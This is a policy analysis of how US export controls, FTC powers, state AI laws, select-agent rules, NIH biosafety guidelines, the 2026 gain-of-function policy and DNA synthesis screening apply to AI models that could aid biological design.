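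Open-weight models are harder to stop. The regulations exclude software that its maker has published for anyone to take. According to Harvard Law Review, this exception might have covered even Fable 5, which customers could only use remotely. The exception fits downloadable weights far better. BIS could try to send its letter before a developer posts the weights, but no court has said whether that would be lawful, and the developer would certainly raise the First Amendment. A letter like the one that worked against Anthropic in an afternoon would be close to useless once thousands of people had copied the weights, because those copies can't be recalled. This matters especially for biology, because Evo 2 and many other biological design tools are open-weight.

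Developers also don't know in advance what would trigger a letter from the Commerce Department. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to ask what evidence the department had, whether it had evaluated other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get its models back (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process the act sets out for identifying emerging technologies.

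In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the directive had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but they don't have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that job belonged to CAISI.

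Courts provide only a weak check. The export act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute companies normally use to challenge an agency. A challenger has to argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the export act, and can't win just by showing that the decision was arbitrary.

### Speed against process

The government says it had to act quickly. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, wrote that the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined. By this account, the letter was a last resort. Writing a regulation takes months, during which attackers can exploit a model's known weakness. Kessler told the committee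 that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the danger, describing the reported weakness as narrow and saying that officials had offered only verbal evidence of it. The company argued that no developer can make safeguards that nobody will ever get around, so recalling every model that had one narrow failure would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic does want the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

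Outsiders can't easily judge who was right about the danger, since the government has not published its evidence and most of the available evidence comes from Anthropic. The argument about process is easier to settle. A published threshold would not have delayed the letter of 12 June. With one, Anthropic would have known what to fix, and everyone else would have known whether the department would treat a rival's model the same way. Equal treatment was in doubt because Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities.

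Abrupt orders also disrupt users. Tom Tugendhat, a member of the UK parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

One reason to act faster in biology than in software is that nobody can take back a working protocol once a user has copied it, while a company can patch a software flaw even after an attacker has found it. But growing and testing a pathogen takes weeks or months, so giving the developer two or three days to respond would usually do little harm.

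### The GPT-5.6 request

On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and released it to a small group of partners. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. It limited the initial release at the government's request and had shared the partners' names with officials, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer.

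OpenAI went along with this but said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders against cyberattacks. It called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process under the cyber order of 2 June.

The government does not appear to have cited any legal power for this request, and it may not have needed one, because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best models over a weekend. In July, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that developers had now seen that BIS could restrict a model's spread if they stayed outside the voluntary process.

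A request like this could delay a model for biological risks as easily as for cyber risks. It is also more flexible than the export letter, because a company can agree to withhold a model from Americans as well as foreigners. But it depends on the company fearing harsher government action if it refuses. A university about to publish a design tool has much less to fear from BIS than OpenAI does, and a developer in China can ignore the request.

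Developers learn about weaknesses partly from outsiders and rivals, and CAISI learns about models partly because developers share them. If a bad finding can lead to a shutdown three days after launch, some people may be slower to report it.

### Other federal powers

The Defense Production Act, which supported Biden's reporting duties, is an unlikely way to stop a release. Its best-known powers are meant to get things made, by letting the President require companies to fill government orders first and direct where scarce materials and services go. A President could perhaps argue that directing a company's computing power elsewhere is a form of allocation, but using that power to keep a finished model off the market would be a very strained reading of the act. Biden relied on a more modest part, which lets the government collect information about industry. A new order on that basis could require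 developers to report the results of biological tests. Officials would then know about a dangerous model before the public did, but they would need some other authority to block its release. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress periodically renews them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it can ask a court for an order to stop one. If a company advertised strong safeguards against biological misuse and knew that they barely worked, the FTC could sue for deception and might obtain an order barring the company from selling the model until the claims were true. A company that promised nothing would be harder to sue successfully, because the FTC would have to show that the product was unfair. That means it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits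 don't outweigh. The possible victims of an engineered virus are mostly not the developer's customers, and the injury is a small chance of something terrible. A court might still find the product unfair, but probably not in the week before a launch. The FTC also has little authority over genuine non-profits and universities, which make many of the design tools.

An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The FTC can use an investigation to force companies to hand over documents, which CAISI cannot do, and some of those documents may describe biological testing. The investigation doesn't suspend any release while it is under way.

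The federal government has influence over AI developers as a customer. An agency could refuse to buy any model whose developer had not let CAISI test it for biological risk, and companies that want the business might comply. But a developer can turn down the contract and release the model anyway. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows the limits of this influence. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company and the Pentagon failed to agree on a contract (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Anthropic sued, and in June it released its most powerful models to date.

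The President could also use emergency sanctions law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency, and a President could declare one over biological weapons. The Treasury has already used the act to cut off some cloud services to Russia. However, the act bars the government from restricting "informational materials", and according to Harvard Law Review, it is an even weaker legal basis than export law for what Lutnick did. Like the export letter, an order under the act would not restrict Americans' own use of a model.

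### State laws and the attempts to override them

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that regulate developers of frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which expressly include expert-level help with a biological weapon, and a report when they release a new frontier model. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns about catastrophic danger. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

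New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish a safety plan and to report incidents within 72 hours. This version relies on disclosure, but the bill that the state legislature first passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have been the closest thing in American law to a ban on dangerous releases.

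So a developer in California can lawfully release a model that is good at designing pathogens if the developer has published its plan, followed it and reported honestly. Federal law requires even less. California's threshold of 10^26 operations also excludes Evo 2, which used about a fortieth of that amount.

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, mostly without a statute authorizing it to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal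 regulation would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The group has a good case, because a President can't repeal a state law by signing an order. But pressure can work without legal authority. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a Utah House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, plans to bring it back.

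Congress could pre-empt the states properly. In June, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan put forward a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports criticism that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill they introduced on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California and New York laws. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones. Lau and colleagues note that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

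The technology industry wants a single national standard. Matt Schruers, who heads one of its trade groups, told a panel on 1 December that conflicting state rules hurt small businesses most and might lead some services to leave certain states. That is a fair worry about the rules he had in mind, on age checks or definitions of AI products, but it applies less to frontier safety plans because those laws cover only a handful of very large developers. Fiefia told the same panel that three years "is a lifetime in AI", but he would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). An engineered epidemic would be one of those risks. The FRONTIER Act lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it, and the full text of Trahan's rewrite was still unpublished at the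 end of November.

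## Do the rules on dangerous biological research reach AI?

Since no federal agency can reliably keep a dangerous model off the market, much depends on the rules that apply once someone starts working with a pathogen. Some of these rules are far stricter than any AI developers face, but they apply to AI mainly when someone tries to make something physical from a model's output.

### The Federal Select Agent Program

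Select agents are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health, such as Ebola virus and ricin. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. The act requires anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent to register first, regardless of who funds the work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) regulates agents that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service regulates those that threaten animals and plants. A few agents, including the anthrax bacterium, threaten both, and laboratories that hold them can register with either agency.

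To register, a laboratory must tell the agency which agents it will hold, where, for what purpose and who will have access. It must also appoint a responsible official to make sure it follows the rules. The FBI runs a security risk assessment on each person who needs access, checking for disqualifying facts listed by Congress, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful drug use or involvement in terrorism. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025) denied access to 18 people in 2024. These checks are good at catching people with a bad record, but the FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was a government scientist who worked with anthrax. Laboratories that hold the agents with the greatest risk of misuse must now also judge for themselves whether staff are suitable, before they get access and while they have it.

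The Federal Select Agent Program carried out 196 inspections in 2024. The CDC did 119, the Agriculture Department did 24, and the two agencies did the other 53 together. Inspectors grade violations by severity. According to the program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, the most serious are immediate threats to health or security, and some findings can lead to an immediate halt to some or all of a laboratory's work.

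The agencies can also suspend or revoke a registration. The statute allows civil penalties of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation. Knowingly possessing a select agent without registration is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. No federal law imposes comparable penalties on an AI developer for carelessly handling a model that could help someone make the same agent.

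All of these rules depend on the list of agents. A list provides certainty, because a laboratory manager can look in the freezer and know whether the law applies. The regulations also cover some unnamed agents, including genetically modified versions of listed ones. If a model suggested a change to Ebola virus and someone made the altered virus, that person would need to register. Someone who made a new virus, or altered an unlisted one, might not.

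*High Risk Research* (2026), a report from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added certain hybrids of the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19 to the federal select agent list in November 2021, nearly two years into the pandemic. HHS could act before such a hybrid caused an outbreak because scientists already understood both parent viruses. A genome-design model could propose a virus with no well-studied parent, and officials can't list an agent before they know that it exists and is dangerous.

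The program also doesn't cover a design held only on a computer. Congress regulated the possession, use and transfer of agents and toxins, and a file containing a genetic sequence is neither. A scientist could use AI to redesign a listed virus on a laptop and email the result to a colleague without either of them having to register. The duty to register begins with physical material. For some listed viruses, that includes genetic material that can produce an infectious form of the virus, so the duty can begin before anyone has made a complete virus.

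### Biosafety committees and the NIH Guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its first rules on genetic engineering nearly 50 years ago. The current version, the *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, covers work with DNA or RNA that people have combined or synthesised, and with cells, organisms and viruses that contain it. An institution that accepts NIH money for such research has to follow the Guidelines in all its work of this kind, including projects that NIH doesn't fund. If it doesn't, NIH can suspend or end its funding.

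The institution must also set up a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside. A scientist who wants to start a project tells the committee which organism is involved, what genetic change the project will make and what precautions the laboratory will take. The committee assesses the risk, sets a containment level from 1 to 4, and checks that the laboratory, the procedures and the staff's training meet that level. Most work that modifies a human pathogen has to wait for the committee's approval, while some low-risk work can begin as soon as the scientist has notified the committee. A few experiments, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need, also require approval from NIH. Since June 2025, NIH has expected institutions to post the minutes of committee meetings online.

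These committees review experiments, so nobody needs their approval to train or use a biological design tool. They get involved when a scientist wants to put a designed sequence into a cell. Even then, a committee may struggle to assess the risk, because it normally starts from what people know about the parent organism. NIH seems aware of this difficulty. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), which sets out a draft replacement for the Guidelines, asks whether the current risk groups are still a useful starting point when scientists modify an agent.

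The draft, from August 2026, would extend the rules from genetic engineering to nearly all laboratory work with biohazards, including unmodified pathogens, toxins and prions. It would apply to all such work at institutions that receive any NIH funding. But it covers only research "in laboratory settings", which leaves out purely computational work. NIH took comments until 19 October and was still considering the draft in mid-November, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes. The final policy would take effect six months after publication.

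Neither version binds a company that takes no NIH money. Some companies follow the Guidelines voluntarily, and a few cities, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, require private laboratories to do so. Federal policy and guidance generally don't cover privately funded research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. In 2023, both GAO and the government's biosecurity advisory board recommended extending federal oversight to some of it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes that it is hard to tell how much private research an extension would cover.

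Some federal laws apply to private laboratories even if they hold no select agents. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and a start-up growing a dangerous virus without proper containment would probably violate it. But the act protects employees, not neighbours, and inspectors often arrive only after an injury or a complaint. A laboratory also needs a CDC permit to import an agent that infects people, and an Agriculture Department permit to import many animal and plant pathogens or move them between states. Neither permit applies to a company that builds a human virus in its own laboratory from DNA made in the United States, and receiving a genetic sequence by email requires no permit.

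### Executive Order 14292

Scientists sometimes make a pathogen more dangerous on purpose, usually to learn what it might become in nature. This is the most controversial kind of gain-of-function research, which includes any work that gives an organism a new or enhanced trait. In two studies published in 2012, for example, researchers modified H5N1 bird flu until it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch respiratory diseases much as people do.

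The Biden administration's 2024 policy divided dangerous biological research into two categories. Category 1 covered research whose results someone could misuse to cause serious harm, and Category 2 covered research on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. According to NIH's *News & Announcements*, the policy was to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order, published by the White House as *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), directed OSTP to revise or replace the policy.

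The order also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries with inadequate oversight. It directed OSTP to write guidance for suspending the rest of this research. Two days later NIH withdrew its plans for the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for such research, as NIH's *Implementation Update* records. In June 2025 NIH suspended support for existing projects that met the order's definition, including collaborations it did not fund, according to its notice as reproduced by the University of Maine.

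The order gave OSTP 120 days to produce a new policy, and OSTP missed that deadline by more than ten months. The order also called for a new policy on synthesis screening, and for a strategy within 180 days to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal money. If the government lacked the authority to carry out that strategy, OSTP was to send the President a proposal for legislation by the same 180-day deadline, at the beginning of November 2025.

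The order makes funding conditions tougher than usual by requiring anyone who receives a federal life-sciences grant or contract to agree that complying with the order is "material to the Government's payment decisions". The wording refers to the False Claims Act, under which a person who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A university that falsely certified its compliance could therefore lose much more than the grant. Whistleblowers can also bring these cases and keep a share of what the government recovers.

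### What the July 2026 policy requires

OSTP approved the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026. It covers two broad categories, dangerous gain-of-function research and international research of concern, each with its own rules.

| Kind of research | Can federal money support it? |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | No |
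| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Yes, after an independent body reviews it to make sure that it is not the dangerous kind |
| Any life-sciences research in a country of concern, or by a listed institution or individual outside the United States | No |
| Other research that could threaten health or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Only after the funder assesses the threat and the institution's ability to manage it |

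A project counts as dangerous gain-of-function research only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of seven outcomes: making a biological agent more harmful, weakening immunity or a vaccine, making the agent resist treatment or escape detection, helping it survive or spread, changing which hosts or tissues it infects, making a population more susceptible to it, or recreating an extinct or eradicated agent. Research is potentially dangerous if it "could potentially" lead to one of the same outcomes, with the same possible consequences.

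The 2026 policy moves from a limited list of regulated pathogens to an approach based on the possible consequences of the research (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Its definition of a biological agent expressly includes bioengineered and synthesised components of microorganisms. Unlike the Select Agent Program, the policy would therefore cover a virus designed by AI as soon as someone proposed to make it with federal money, even if nothing like it had ever existed.

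Suppose a university virologist wants a grant to find out whether a bat virus could adapt to human cells. Before applying, she has to decide whether the project meets either definition and attest to her answer in writing. If it might, she and her institution's review entity, a group of at least five people with relevant expertise, initially analyze its risks and benefits. A designated university official certifies that the application is accurate. The funding agency then checks her attestation. If it is considering the project and thinks the work might qualify, it asks for a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, and sends both to a single government-wide review body. That body normally has 90 days to make a recommendation, but the funding agency makes the decision.

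The review body can also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which scientists said their work was not covered. The process otherwise depends heavily on scientists to flag their own projects. If the virologist gets her grant and the virus unexpectedly turns out to be more dangerous, she must stop immediately and notify the university and the funder within 24 hours.

A scientist or institution that violates the policy may immediately lose current funding and become ineligible for federal life-sciences money for up to five years. The government may hold an institution responsible for a violation by one of its researchers. False certifications can also lead to liability under the False Claims Act.

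The drafting is careless in places. Scientists may conduct potential dangerous gain-of-function research after review, and they must have a risk mitigation plan for it. Yet the definitions at the end describe that plan as "not a plan on how to allow for the performance of" dangerous or potential dangerous gain-of-function research. Presumably the drafters meant that scientists must change an experiment until it no longer falls in either category.

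Funding agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions, which have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School was still advising its researchers to watch for guidance from NIH. Projects NIH had already identified as potentially dangerous remained on hold. The order's suspension continues until agencies have both issued their guidance and set up the new reviews.

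### What the policy does about AI

The U.S. Government policy deals with AI in a single paragraph. It applies to proposals that include plans to make or modify a biological agent in a way that meets either gain-of-function definition, even when the plans came from computational research. Purely computational research, including building models and using them to design new biological agents, is "not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". An entity of concern is a country, institution or individual on lists that the government was due to establish by November.

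For computational work, the ban depends on who does the research and where, not on how dangerous it is. A federally funded team in Ohio may train a model to design viruses that evade vaccines, so long as nobody proposes to make them. But the team can't use federal money for work done at a laboratory in a country of concern, even on a harmless model of plant proteins. This approach makes some sense as a way to keep American research money from rivals, but it does little to stop misuse of a model.

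Research that the policy doesn't prohibit can still be subject to its other requirements. Institutions with federal life-sciences funding have to evaluate all their life-sciences research, which the policy defines to include bioinformatics, against the policy's definitions. So the Ohio team would probably still have to attest that its project wasn't dangerous gain-of-function research. It could do so truthfully, because the definition requires research "with a biological agent" and a computer file isn't one. The policy also directs institutions not to publish information that compromises national security, so a university might have to withhold a dangerous design, but the policy doesn't explain how to decide.

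OSTP must also convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. The policy gives the group no power to review or stop projects, so Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) overstates the group's role when it calls it a new oversight body that will review the technology's use and development.

There is a good case for exempting computational work from review. Scientists use the same models to design vaccines and to predict which mutations a virus might acquire, and most of the designs are never made in a laboratory. Making every such project wait 90 days for a review would delay useful research and catch very few dangerous projects. But the case is weaker when a team plans to release a design tool publicly, because later users may not have federal grants. The Ohio team could publish its model, and a privately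 funded laboratory elsewhere could make what it designs without submitting anything to the review body.

### Research without federal money

Under the policy, a university that receives federal life-sciences money must look for dangerous gain-of-function research among its privately funded projects and report it to its main federal funder every year. The policy strongly encourages the university to have plans to stop such research but does not forbid it. Institutions with no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. Those that don't may find it harder to get federal grants or contracts later, which is little incentive for a company that never intends to apply for them.

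The government acknowledges the problem in the policy's first footnote, which says that "additional statutory action is required" to make sure that every American entity stops doing and funding dangerous gain-of-function research. Under the policy, an interagency group will explore further regulation or legislation, including for privately funded research. The strategy due in November 2025 was supposed to do this, so the government was apparently still planning to start the work eight months after the deadline.

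A Republican bill, H.R. 3677, would give the executive order the force of law, making its funding rules harder for a later President to revoke. PolicySoup's *Executive Order 14292 Act of 2025* lists the bill as introduced on 3 June 2025 and referred to committee, and it faces the same January deadline as the AI bills. Most of the order concerns federal money, and for other research it mainly directs officials to develop a strategy. The bill would therefore not by itself require a private laboratory to do anything new.

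### How the Health Department reviews risky research

The new reviews will depend heavily on HHS, which funds much of the country's pathogen research. In January 2026 GAO reported that four HHS agencies, including NIH and the CDC, had procedures for assessing risk before approving a project that were generally consistent with federal biosafety guidance. Reviewers identify the risks of the pathogen and the experiment, judge whether the precautions are adequate, and can refuse to fund a project whose risks they can't reduce. GAO examined documents and interviewed officials, which provides evidence that the procedures are reasonable as written but not that reviewers made the right decisions.

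The most demanding reviews appear to have been rare. From December 2017 to June 2024, NIH supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the agents and toxins covered by the older policies on dual-use research. But between 2017, when HHS began its special review for enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, and July 2025, NIH referred only four projects to it. Scientists changed three to make them acceptable, and HHS did not fund the fourth. There may have been so few referrals because very few projects were that dangerous, or because NIH's staff read the definition narrowly.

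GAO's main criticism was that HHS agencies did not routinely publish information about the outcomes of their reviews and the precautions they required, although they shared it with other federal officials. Food and Drug Administration officials told GAO that they didn't publish it because they weren't required to. Other officials favoured releasing general figures, such as how many projects their agencies had turned down because of risk. GAO recommended that HHS publish this kind of information regularly, with allowance for security. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed, but promised more openness once a new policy was in place.

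The July policy partly achieves this by requiring the new review body to publish an annual report on its recommendations. However, funding agencies send the White House their own reports on the projects the body reviewed, and the policy doesn't require them to publish those. Outsiders may still find it hard to tell whether scientists and agencies are flagging the right projects for review.

### Scientists' objections and the government's defence

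Most of the public argument over the policy has been about virology, not AI. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that infectious disease and biosafety experts fear the ban will weaken preparations for future outbreaks by limiting research that was already carefully regulated. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed some of the 2025 order's steps against misuse but also warned that the order "threatens crucial research" (*Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*).

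In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya (2026) defends the policy as the first explicit ban on research that can "significantly endanger American lives" and points to its independent reviews and stronger enforcement. The HHS office for preparedness and response (ASPR) argues that the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard". ASPR adds in its summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products.

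Some scientists support the ban too. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson accuses two critics, W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff, of confusing ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind, and in *Headwinds and harm* he challenges them to name one case in which the dangerous kind helped to produce a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. GAO had asked eight experts a similar question. Seven said that such research had advanced scientific knowledge, but they split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. One of the four who thought it had helped cited its use in producing the COVID-19 virus quickly in cell culture for vaccine testing. That work probably would not count as dangerous under the July policy, so Wain-Hobson's challenge still seems fair.

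The critics' objection to the definitions is stronger. A virus that infects only bacteria is a "biological agent" under the policy, because the term includes anything microbial that can harm a "living organism". Researchers who want to treat infections with such viruses often change which bacteria the viruses attack, and changing an agent's host range is one of the seven outcomes. Hardly anyone would call this work dangerous. The requirement of "significant negative societal consequences" keeps it out of the banned category, but applying that requirement is a matter of judgement. The policy therefore sets a single standard, as HHS claims, but not a very clear one.

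Some of this vagueness is needed to cover agents that nobody has made yet, and AI makes that coverage more valuable. A precise list would be easier to follow but would miss new designs. But the penalties make the vagueness more harmful, because a scientist can lose federal funding for up to five years for failing to recognise and report that a project has unexpectedly become dangerous. The safest course for scientists is therefore to avoid borderline projects, including useful ones. NIH could reduce this problem by adding worked examples to its guidance, with at least a few that begin with a sequence designed by AI.

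## Who controls orders for synthetic DNA?

A genetic design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and most laboratories do that by ordering DNA from a company. Whoever checks those orders can stop a dangerous design, regardless of which AI model produced it or whether the model's developer tried to prevent misuse. For years, suppliers mostly set their own rules for these checks. In November 2026, the White House set stricter rules for customers with federal research money, but those rules don't cover private customers.

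Checks on DNA orders matter for known pathogens as well as new designs. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists built poliovirus from chemically synthesised genetic material. Someone who wants a listed virus may no longer need a sample from a registered laboratory, so locked freezers and background checks can't block every route to it.

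### How suppliers screen an order

When an order arrives, software compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, called a sequence of concern, the supplier looks into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before filling, delaying or refusing the order. Good practice also includes keeping records so that investigators can later find out who bought what.

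Screening the sequence and checking the customer compensate for each other's weaknesses. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may order the same gene, and software that checks only the sequence can't tell them apart. Checking the customer helps distinguish them but works badly against insiders. The scientists whose accounts Anthropic banned in September 2026 had real jobs in science and might well have passed a customer check.

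False alarms are common because harmless organisms share many genes with their dangerous relatives. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers following the older federal standard flagged a sequence mainly when its closest match belonged to a regulated agent. This kept alarms manageable, but it relied on a list of agents, much as the Select Agent Program does.

### From voluntary guidance to a funding condition

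Companies began screening before the government asked them to. Epstein and colleagues trace the first screening software to private efforts in the mid-2000s and describe American practice as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. HHS published a draft of its first guidance in November 2009 and received 22 responses. The final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), was voluntary and covered only double-stranded DNA. Many larger suppliers joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol.

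HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) widened the department's earlier advice to cover customers as well as suppliers, and RNA as well as DNA. It kept the recommendation to screen for regulated organisms and toxins, but added that screening should eventually cover every sequence known to help an organism cause disease or a toxin do harm. In a companion guide, ASPR, the department's preparedness office, asked makers of benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA in a customer's own laboratory, to verify who was buying the machines.

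All this was only advice until April 2024, when OSTP, acting under President Biden's AI order, made screening a funding condition. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) presented screening as a way to manage AI risks. Recipients of federal life-sciences money would have to buy from suppliers that followed the framework, but suppliers would vouch for their own compliance. Brookhaven National Laboratory, for example, wrote the condition into its contract terms and let a supplier satisfy it with a statement on a public website.

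The 2024 framework first required suppliers to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the individual units of DNA and RNA. After 13 October 2026 the minimum would fall to 50, and suppliers would have to look for sequences whose function made them dangerous, even if they matched nothing on a regulated list.

President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research interrupted this by giving OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, noted in its response that the order called for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. OSTP had used the same three adjectives in 2024. The two administrations mostly agreed on what screening should achieve, and the new order mainly added enforcement.

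OSTP missed this deadline too. In June 2026 Senator Ossoff's office (2026) noted in a letter that more than 400 days had passed since the order, and asked whether a replacement existed and what statutory authority OSTP needed. Eleven days before the old framework's October change, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government still had not issued its promised guidance on how to apply the new test. Suppliers were preparing for a harder standard under a framework that the President had already ordered OSTP to revise or replace.

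### The National Policy of November 2026

The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms in detail. NTI campaigns for a legal mandate, so it has reason to stress the policy's limits, but it also calls the design workable.

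Everyone who receives federal life-sciences money, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers ("Adherent Suppliers" in the policy). To qualify, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides with software that NIST has verified, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The requirements phase in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

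The biggest change from 2024 is that someone other than the supplier now checks whether the screening works. NIST will red-team the software and the suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Under the old framework, a supplier could have bought good software, switched it off on busy days, and still posted an honest-looking statement on its website. A tester who placed orders without warning would be harder to deceive.

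The new policy is also stricter on benchtop machines, which must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. Laboratories may use them offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines, but a customer who already owned one could print DNA without a supplier reviewing each job.

Customers who break the rules face much the same penalties as under the July 2026 research policy, including loss of federal funding for up to five years and liability under the False Claims Act. A supplier that cheats would presumably lose its certification and therefore its customers with federal grants. But the policy can't fine a company that takes no federal money.

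### Who does what

OSTP was responsible for producing the policy. It has no inspectors and can influence suppliers only through the conditions other agencies attach to their funding. Funding agencies such as NIH have to put the new terms into grants and contracts and withhold money from recipients who break them.

NIST has the most work. It will write the standards for screening and for verifying customers, test the software, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* programme was already working on screening before the new policy. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, many of whom develop screening tools, compared such tools on a common set of test sequences from NIST. This kind of comparison can show whether two programs disagree about the same order,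 which a customer could not tell from the suppliers' own statements.

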